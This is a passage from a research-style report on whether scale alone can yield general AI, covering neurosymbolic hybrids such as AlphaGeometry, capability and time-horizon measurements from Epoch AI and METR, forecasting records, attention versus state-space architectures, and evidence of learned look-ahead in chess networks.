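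Later work makes AlphaGeometry weaker evidence that geometry needs both neural and symbolic parts. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, built a fully symbolic solver that came within four problems of AlphaGeometry. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry raised the total to 27 of the 30 problems. Then *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reported that a deduction program could solve 25 when it added points at random and 28 when it used heuristics to choose them. So on these problems, a program could match or beat AlphaGeometry without a trained language model.

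The symbolic half of a hybrid system may not be essential either, since OpenAI's reasoning model later reached gold-medal level on IMO problems with a long chain of thought. AlphaGeometry remains a good example of how a hybrid can work, and in 2024 it was far ahead of GPT-4 alone.

### What AI researchers expect

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) gives a rough idea of how many researchers think symbolic methods are needed. It had 475 respondents, of whom 67 percent worked mainly in academia and about a fifth were students. Slightly over 55 percent, or about 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning. When AAAI asked them for the "minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning", 61.8 percent said at least half, and 24.8 percent said three quarters or more. The remaining 38.2 percent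 said a quarter or less.

On another question, 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The question covered all current approaches, including existing hybrids, so those who doubted scaling did not necessarily favor symbolic methods.

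It is also hard to say what "half symbolic" would mean. In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the symbolic part of AlphaGeometry took 63.8 percent of its running time on one graphics processor but did only 19.3 percent of the arithmetic. Two people who agreed completely about how to build a system could give AAAI different percentages because they measured its symbolic share differently.

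The survey shows that doubts about scale are common among AI researchers, well beyond a few prominent critics, but it can't show that the doubters are right. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, so those with a special interest in reasoning may be overrepresented.

### Symbols with the wrong meaning

A group of researchers who build neurosymbolic systems met at a workshop in France in October 2026, and *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes two main problems they face. They must ensure that a symbol has the same meaning in the network and the symbolic program, and they must limit the amount of computation required.

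They illustrate the first with pictures of handwritten digits. A network is given three pictures and assigns a digit to each. It is trained without the correct labels, using only the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule perfectly without learning anything about digits by labeling every picture 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

In the usual version of the task, a person supplies the correct sum for each pair of pictures. If the sum is 7, calling both pictures 0 no longer works. Better training signals can rule out particular shortcuts, but the designer has to anticipate those shortcuts or notice them in time.

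A shortcut can also stay hidden until conditions change. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It might learn to label pedestrians as red lights and still stop whenever it should. If engineers then reused those labels in an ambulance, which may cross a red light but must stop for pedestrians, the ambulance could run someone over while correctly following its rules.

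This weakens one of the main arguments for symbolic methods, that people can check how a system reached its answer. A user can see that the program stopped because of a "red light" without knowing what the network applies that label to. Researchers can train the network on labelled examples of each concept, or let users correct its labels, but labelling takes work, and Marra and colleagues know of no general solution.

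### The cost of exact reasoning

When a network assigns probabilities to several readings of an image, a symbolic program may have to consider every possibility. For example, to find the probability that two handwritten digits add up to 7, a program sums the probabilities of eight pairs, from 0 and 7 to 7 and 0. Two pictures have 100 possible combinations of digits, but 20 pictures have 10²⁰. For ordinary addition, a program can save work by going column by column. Other rules have no such structure, and in the worst case the computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially.

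Marra and colleagues reply that programs can often use approximations, and that the difficulty of exact reasoning is no reason to conclude that neurosymbolic AI as a whole can't scale. In protein design, for example, approximate methods have allowed training on samples with several thousand amino acids that all affect one another. But an approximation may lose some accuracy, or the guarantee that made the symbolic part attractive.

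They also answer a common objection to training the two parts together. Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, according to Scientific American. Networks learn through small adjustments to their parameters, and a rule that is either true or false doesn't change by small amounts. But the probability that two digits add up to 7 changes smoothly as the network adjusts its probability for each digit. Training can use that probability to improve the network without changing the rules of addition.

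Most hybrids work in only one area, which is a problem for anyone who wants general intelligence. AlphaGeometry's engine, for example, handles only geometry. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) calls it intractable for experts to write from scratch a symbolic system as broad as a language model, citing Cyc as the example, and hopes to merge many existing symbolic systems automatically. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus welcomes a hybrid that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival, but says it was built for its particular task and that a general system would have to work out what each new task needs.

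Sutton told Scientific American that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake", which is consistent with his bitter lesson. This objection is strongest against systems that need people to write rules for every subject. It is weaker against Chollet's approach, which searches for new programs, and against AlphaGeometry's training data, which was generated with a large amount of computation and without human proofs.

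### Companies betting on a combination

Several companies are trying to make neurosymbolic systems more general. Scientific American reports that IBM supports the approach as a path to general intelligence, and Chollet co-founded Ndea in 2025 to work on program search aided by neural networks. The publication Transformer describes a few new startups of this kind, including Unreasonable Labs, which raised $13.5 million in March 2026, a little over one percent of what LeCun's and Silver's new companies have each raised.

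Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a very dense net whose holes shrink with more data and parameters but never all close. Cao thinks people have new ideas by constantly revising a web of concepts, whereas a language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it can only recombine what it learned in training. Cao wants to add a symbolic procedure that can revise concepts while the system is in use.

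In an early demonstration, an engineer asked the company's platform to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, a difficult combination. The company says the platform produced a successful design, a layered lattice covered in scales like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and her editor then separately gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, and got something similar that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists have been publishing papers on lattices inspired by butterfly wings for decades, so the model's training data probably included some of that work. A better test would give both systems a problem with no published solution and have engineers build and compare the designs.

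## How far scale has gone and how much attention contributes

In late 2024, many researchers began to suspect that each increase in scale was bringing smaller gains than the last, which fits Cao's image of a net whose holes never all close. With two more years of models, that suspicion is now easier to check. A separate question is whether what scale has achieved depends on attention, or whether a different network of the same size would have done as well.

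### The doubts of 2024 and 2025

Some people worried that developers would run out of training text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. They projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if the trend at the time continued. Meta had already trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, so training sets could grow about twentyfold before they used all the available text.

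Developers can partly get around this limit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training on new text. In a later report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI judged that developers could probably overcome the limits on data, electricity and computing power until 2030.

The other worry was that larger pretrained models were disappointing. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. By OpenAI's own figures, it solved 36.7 percent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest, a large gain over GPT-4o's 9.3 percent. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length, solved 87.3 percent.

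That month Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, wrote that pure scaling had failed. His main example was Grok 3, which still made elementary mistakes even though xAI had trained it with 15 times the computation of Grok 2. He expected longer reasoning to help only for a while. Developers were demonstrating it on mathematics and code, where they can generate huge amounts of checked data, and he doubted it would work on open-ended problems.

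Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has reached a related view, although he is one of the people most responsible for the enthusiasm about large networks. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. The publication Transformer quotes him as saying that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, because models generalise much worse than people do. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it. Most people would expect a student who practises for only 100 hours and also does well to have the better career.

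Some people who expected rapid progress were also a little disappointed. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4, without a very large jump in ability. He still estimated that progress in 2025 was about 50 percent faster than its historical rate.

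### A single scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, is useful only for a short time because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this by combining many benchmarks and estimating how hard each one is from the scores of models that took several of them.

The fit treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of its capability C minus the benchmark's difficulty D:

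score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 0.2 and the difficulty D is 150, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50 percent, one at 160 would score 88 percent and one at 170 would score 98 percent. A model at 180 would score less than 2 points higher than the one at 170, so this benchmark could hardly distinguish them. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 175, the same two models would score 27 and 73 percent.

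The index's units are arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can change older scores by a few points.

Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 and reported a week later that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Claude's score is 24 points above that of GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier. The gain over the 14 months before GPT-5 was 20 points. On this measure, progress has not slowed since Marcus and Sutskever expressed their doubts.

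The index combines abilities that can change independently. Lee separates them in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, where GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Mathematics scores have risen especially fast. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's best score on its hardest tier rose from under 10 percent in early 2026 to 88 percent a few models later.

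### How long a task models can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people need for a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives models the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with an eight-hour horizon may need only twenty minutes for a task that would take a person eight hours.

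The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

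*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. A developer that uses 1 percent of its computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold with little effect on its total. Once the share is 30 percent, another tenfold increase requires much more total computation. The reasoning is sound, but METR's figures from November don't show a slowdown yet.

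The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

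The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the fast growth on the chart came from models moving through this easier range, but they passed it some time ago.

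### Work that nobody can check automatically

Marcus's point about mathematics and code has held up better than his claim about scaling. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on judgment tasks too. METR rated the best recent designs "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier clearly below it.

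Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The largest reported gap is in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which uses data OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. His comparison implies that their models could do real research tasks of only about 12 and 9 minutes with 80 percent reliability. Estimates extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer for the same models. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

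Naam discusses the objection that an 80 percent threshold exaggerates the gap if some real tasks are impossible. If 15 of every 100 requests fail because a file is missing or the request makes no sense, a model has to succeed at 80 of the other 85, or 94 percent, to count as 80 percent reliable. Impossible tasks could explain part of a fortyfold difference, but not why Epoch's staff judged finished work inadequate.

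### What forecasters expected

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly all groups had expected too little progress, which suggests that returns from scale are not running out. The public and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent in September.

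Some of his evidence has little to do with the models' ability. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by his count it reached $100 billion in July. Revenue depends on prices and customers as well as on how good the models are.

The surprise also came mostly in 2026. When Epoch AI scored forecasts for 2025, the median was close on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a best time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered this much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, though METR had moved to harder tasks in the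 meantime.

### Where the gains came from

A rising index shows that models have improved, but not why. Developers have increased pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute during the same years that they found better algorithms. If compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow tenfold while the index rises by 20 points, attributing all 20 points to compute fits the data as well as attributing them all to algorithms. To separate the causes, researchers need models that differ in only one of them.

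The effect of inference compute is easy to isolate, because the same model can be run with more reasoning. Changing only GPT-5's reasoning setting raised its score on long multiplication from 14.2 to 97.8 percent. For reinforcement learning, the clearest public example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In January 2025 DeepSeek applied only reinforcement learning to a pretrained model that solved 15.6 percent of the problems in the contest on which OpenAI tested GPT-4.5. The resulting model solved 71 percent. Its answers also became much longer, so part of the gain came from learning to use more inference compute.

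Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. By this rough comparison, most of the recent pace seems to depend on reinforcement learning and long answers. Pretraining scale accounts for only part of the 6 points, because those models also benefited from better data and algorithms.

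In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated how much of the progress in pretraining came from better algorithms and how much from more computation. They fitted a scaling law to over 200 results from 2012 to 2023, adding a term that lets each unit of computation become more effective over time. Better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given error about every eight months, but growth in computation contributed even more. Their data end before reasoning models, so they don't show what has driven progress since.

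AI's help with research, which Amodei emphasises, may also have contributed to the latest acceleration. METR examined internal evidence on this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America, METR estimated that the speed of progress may have doubled. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI labour. A forum comment, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), redraws METR's published chart and suggests that it fits a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a moderately faster trend. On that reading, model size still matters a good deal.

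Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labour has increased progress substantially, but adds that some of the speed-up came from progress being easier to make than before, as with reinforcement learning. He also points out that some algorithms may help only at a large scale. If so, nobody can cleanly separate the algorithm's contribution from that of the computation, because the gains depend on having both.

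This evidence counts strongly against the narrow reading of "scale suffices", in which a pretrained network answers at once, because GPT-4.5 did not match what o3-mini did. The middle reading looks much stronger than it did in early 2025, at least for work that a program can check.

### Learning from less, and learning later

Sutskever's complaint about generalisation doesn't depend on whether scores keep rising. People learn from far less data than models do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla trained on about 14,000 times as many tokens. People also learn to drive with far less practice. A reporter for the publication Transformer passed her driving test after 50 supervised hours, or roughly 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour,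 while Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles.

The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage over machines. A teenager who begins to drive has already spent 16 years seeing and moving, on top of the head start from evolution that Amodei mentioned. People also can't learn every skill this quickly. Nobody learns to predict how proteins fold from 50 hours of practice. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general.

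Transformers also need much less text than developers usually give them. The winning entries in the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, were transformers trained on 100 million words or fewer. They beat models trained on trillions of words on the contest's tests, which mostly cover grammar and language understanding. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues held the amount of text fixed and spent more computation on it. They limited the size of the parameters more strongly and averaged the predictions of several models. Their best recipe needed about one-fifth as much text as a standard one, which is a useful saving but small compared with the 14,000-fold gap.

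How much this inefficiency matters depends on what general intelligence requires. A model that needs many examples can still master a task if a developer can collect or generate enough of them. But this report's definition of general intelligence includes unfamiliar tasks, for which large numbers of examples may not exist.

Sutton and Javed's other complaint, that learning stops after training, now has some direct evidence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game with experience. The first results suggested that models struggle to improve, though these results come from only one game.

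Believers in scale reply that a model can save notes on what went wrong and read them before the next attempt. Developers also release new models every few months, trained on more recent data. Both help, but notes, like the medical rules of the 1970s, contain only what could be put into words, and a new release doesn't include what one company's model learned last week. If models fail at EBR-bench even when they can read a record of their earlier games, they have trouble using experience as well as storing it.

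### Does attention make scale work?

None of this shows that scaling requires attention in particular. Before the transformer, the standard networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time, updating a fixed-size memory that summarizes the text so far. A transformer instead stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text.

In their 2020 paper on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network designed to remember for longer. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as transformers of the same size did. But they stopped benefiting from extra context after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers kept improving through the whole passage of about 1,000 tokens. Larger LSTMs predicted better than smaller ones but fell further behind the transformers.

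Ho's team estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examines the sources of that gain. In small experiments, Gundlach's team could account for less than a hundredfold gain. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformers' error fell faster as computation increased. By extrapolating this difference to large models, they could account for a gain of nearly 7,000 times, most of which came from the switch to transformers.

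A small difference in the exponent can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose the removable error shrinks as C^−0.10 for one network and C^−0.12 for another, where C is the computation, and the two errors are equal when C is 1. To match the second network, the first needs about 16 times as much computation when the second uses a million units, and 100 times as much when it uses ten billion. A researcher who compared them only using little computation would conclude that the choice hardly matters.

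So attention made scaling more effective than it had been with LSTMs. The estimate for large models is an extrapolation, though, because nobody has trained an LSTM the size of GPT-4. The estimate also doesn't rule out a newer network that scales equally well.

### State-space models and the cost of a fixed memory

Attention's computation grows much faster than the length of the text, which is a good reason to look for an alternative. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so 1,000 tokens require about 500,000 comparisons and a million tokens require about 500 billion. A network with a fixed-size memory makes one update per token, however long the text is.

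State-space models are the best-known recent networks of this kind. In the simplest form, the new state is the old state times a factor, plus a contribution from the current token. With a factor of 0.9, a token's contribution falls to about half a percent of its original size after 50 steps. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, computes the factor from the token itself, so the network can learn to keep a name in its state and let filler words fade. In their tests, a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters predicted text as well as transformers twice its size.

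A fixed-size memory has a limit that no training can remove. For example, a network with only three bits of memory has eight possible memory states. It reads a four-bit string and is then asked for one of the bits. There are 16 possible strings, so at least two, say 0110 and 0111, must leave the memory in the same state. If the question is about the last bit, the network outputs the same answer for both strings and gets one wrong. A network with attention still has all four positions stored when the question arrives, so it can form a query for the fourth position and read the value there.

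The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model keeps about five million numbers in memory, which would be plenty for a telephone directory. But such models fail well before they run out of room, because they have to select what to keep before they receive the question. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) tested this by giving pretrained models a list of names and telephone numbers and asking for one number. Once the list was long enough, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than the Mamba model, which has nearly seven times as many.

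This kind of recall also matters for ordinary text, which often repeats names and phrases. In *Zoology* (2023), Simran Arora and colleagues compared transformers with another family of attention-free networks and traced 82 percent of the difference in prediction error to tokens that could be predicted by recalling something earlier in the passage.

One remedy is to keep a few attention layers for recall and replace the rest with layers that need less compute. Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia tested this in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) by training 8-billion-parameter models on the same data. The pure state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but fell behind on copying and on learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with attention in 7 percent of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

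### What open-weight models use

Several companies that release downloadable models have since adopted such mixtures. Linear attention, in the table, is a relative of the state-space model with a fixed-size memory. A sliding window is ordinary attention that reaches back only a set number of tokens.

| Model | Released | Layers with full attention | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 1 in 8 | Linear attention |
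| Google's Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1 in 6 | Window of 1,024 tokens |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | August 2025 | 1 in 2 | Window of 128 tokens |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 1 in 4 | Linear attention |
| Moonshot's Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 1 in 4 | Linear attention |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | All | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | None | Attention to 2,048 selected tokens |

Developers disagree about how much full attention a model can do without. Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear outperformed an otherwise identical model with full attention while using up to 75 percent less memory for long texts. But Kimi Linear is a fairly small research model, and Moonshot's flagship, Kimi K2, uses full attention in every layer. MiniMax returned to full attention after finding that its earlier mixed design did fine on standard benchmarks but was clearly weaker at multi-step reasoning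 in large models. Alibaba, by contrast, again used full attention in only one of every four layers in its much larger Qwen3.5 in February 2026.

DeepSeek kept attention but made it selective. A small component that needs little compute scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention processes only the 2,048 with the highest scores. The model still stores the whole text, so it can go back to any part of it, as long as the small component scores the right tokens highly. Zhipu, another Chinese company, adopted the same method for GLM-5 in early 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their largest models for outsiders to tell what mixture those use.

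The title *Attention Is All You Need* originally claimed only that a translation system could do without recurrence and convolution. Read as a claim about what intelligence needs, it was never true even of the transformer, since about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard layer belong to the small network that processes each position separately. In *Attention is not all you need* (2021), Yihe Dong and colleagues proved that without this network, and without the connections that carry each vector past a layer unchanged, stacked attention layers quickly make the vectors at all positions nearly identical. The title is even less accurate for some models of 2025 and 2026, in which three-quarters or more of the layers have no full attention. There is good evidence for the more modest claim that a language model needs some way to look back at the exact text, and every model in the table still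 uses attention for that.

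## Whether neural networks learn to search for themselves

Attention has no built-in step for trying an option and undoing it, so a transformer that searches must have learned to. It might compare possibilities within its layers before producing a token, or write them out in a chain of thought. Chess is a good place to look for search within the layers because strong engines show what a search should find.

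### Chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict a chess engine's scores for moves. They took positions from 10 million games between people on Lichess. In each position, the engine, Stockfish 16, searched for 50 milliseconds per legal move and estimated the chance of winning after it, which gave 15.3 billion scored moves. To play, the largest transformer scores each legal move once, and ordinary software picks the highest-scoring move without building a tree of replies.

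This player reached a grandmaster-level Lichess rating of 2,895 against people in blitz, a fast form of chess. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. People often resign when they are losing, while programs play on and exploit occasional mistakes. People and programs also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. A tournament between programs better shows what search adds. In the table, AlphaZero and its open-source relative Leela Chess Zero play either with their value networks alone or with a search of 400 rounds per move.

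| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's scores | 2,299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish, as used to score the training moves | – | 2,711 |

Search adds 440 points to Leela's rating, so Leela without search would score only about 7 percent against Leela with search. The transformer is about as far behind the engine it was trained to imitate. Increasing its size from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but then doubling it added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether further scaling would close the gap.

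The transformer also had a little help from search. In overwhelmingly winning positions, it often gave several moves almost the same score and switched between plans, so the researchers had Stockfish check those positions and choose among the transformer's top moves.

Stockfish did most of the search before the transformer played its first game, running for the equivalent of 24 continuous years to score the training moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper on Leela's newer networks, describes this project as distilling a search algorithm into a transformer. Leela's own networks also learn from the results of search, as AlphaZero's did.

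The experiment shows that a network can absorb much of what a search finds and apply it to new positions, but not that it could reach this level without examples scored by a search. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that OpenAI had not built for chess, offers some evidence on that question, having reached a rating of 1,755 against programs on Lichess. It probably learned mostly from records of human games, but the players in those games looked ahead too.

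If a chess network has learned to search, and not just to predict what a search would find in ordinary positions, it should also play well in unfamiliar ones. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer to copy Stockfish's best moves and tested it on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. The transformer was 115 rating points stronger than Stockfish at skill level 2 of 20 in ordinary chess, but slightly weaker than level 1 in Chess960. Stockfish searches from whatever position it is given, so an unfamiliar start has little effect on its play.

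The transformer's Lichess rating was about the same in both games, perhaps because its human opponents also rely on familiar openings. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90 percent of its moves were legal but only 2 percent matched Stockfish's top move, so it had learned how the pieces move much better than how to plan with them.

### Looking ahead inside the network

Good moves alone can't show whether a network looks ahead or just recognises promising patterns. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues therefore looked inside Leela's move-choosing network, which they ran without the search program. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares.

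In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook will land two turns later.

To test this, the researchers changed the board slightly so that a different move was best. They ran the network on both boards, copied the vector for a single square from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much less probable the correct move became. Across 22,500 puzzles, copying the vector for the square where the third move would land, in one of the later layers, had an average effect that would cut a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential square unrelated to the solution or the change, chosen separately for each puzzle, had an average effect that would cut 50 percent only to about 37 percent.

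They also found an attention operation that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of its weights to zero was enough to cut a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less. Finally, they trained a small classifier to read the third move from the network's vectors, and it was right 92 percent of the time.

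This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only in a selected set of positions. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not, and many involve sacrificing a piece. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. A search program also does more than follow one good line, because it compares many lines and returns to those it has explored less.

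*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the same network considers more than one line of play. In 609 puzzles with two good continuations, disturbing the squares that mattered to one continuation often made the network choose the other. The paper also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' turns, although the seventh was hard to detect and seems close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead. The results varied greatly with the type of position.

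The network may find the right move but not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the vectors after each layer into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the solution but the final layer gave a different move. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. Its later layers seemed to favour safe moves over sacrifices, and when the researchers shifted its vectors away from safety, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

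In 97 percent of the puzzles, the network's estimate of the outcome was better after the correct move than after the move it chose. A very simple search that tried both moves and compared the estimates would have ranked the correct one higher. Explicit search has a practical advantage over learned look-ahead because it always makes this comparison.

### Why written steps help

A network that chooses a move in one pass can't spend longer on a harder position, because it always has the same number of layers. The same limit applies to any task with many steps that depend on each other.

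Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 2 and 5. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap (3, 5, 5, 2) needs only the last position and the next swap at each step, so it can follow a list of swaps of any length.

A model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps inside its layers. It can handle more than one swap per layer by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. Ten rounds cover about 1,000 swaps, but a longer list needs more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed. A mathematical shortcut avoids this problem for four cups or fewer, but computer scientists believe that none exists for five.

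*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer can compute when it writes out different numbers of steps. In the table, n is the length of the input. The results assume an idealised form of attention and some widely believed conjectures about computation.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, which excludes the five cups |
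| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Any task that needs only a fixed set of states, such as the position of the ball |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some fixed power of n |

Experiments support the theory. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as combining permutations, the general form of the cup problem. Accuracy improved the most in networks with few layers. A network can also take more steps without writing anything, by passing its vectors through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares this approach with written steps.

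*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can carry out any computer program if there is no limit on the number of steps it writes out. That includes Monte Carlo tree search, so an outside search program can't solve any problem that a transformer couldn't. However, the theorems show only that suitable parameters exist. Training may fail to find them, as it did with multiplication.

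Carrying out a large search in words would also be extremely inefficient. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token does roughly 200 billion operations to write one token, while Stockfish examines tens of millions of positions per second on an ordinary processor. A written search therefore has to compensate by choosing much better options to examine.

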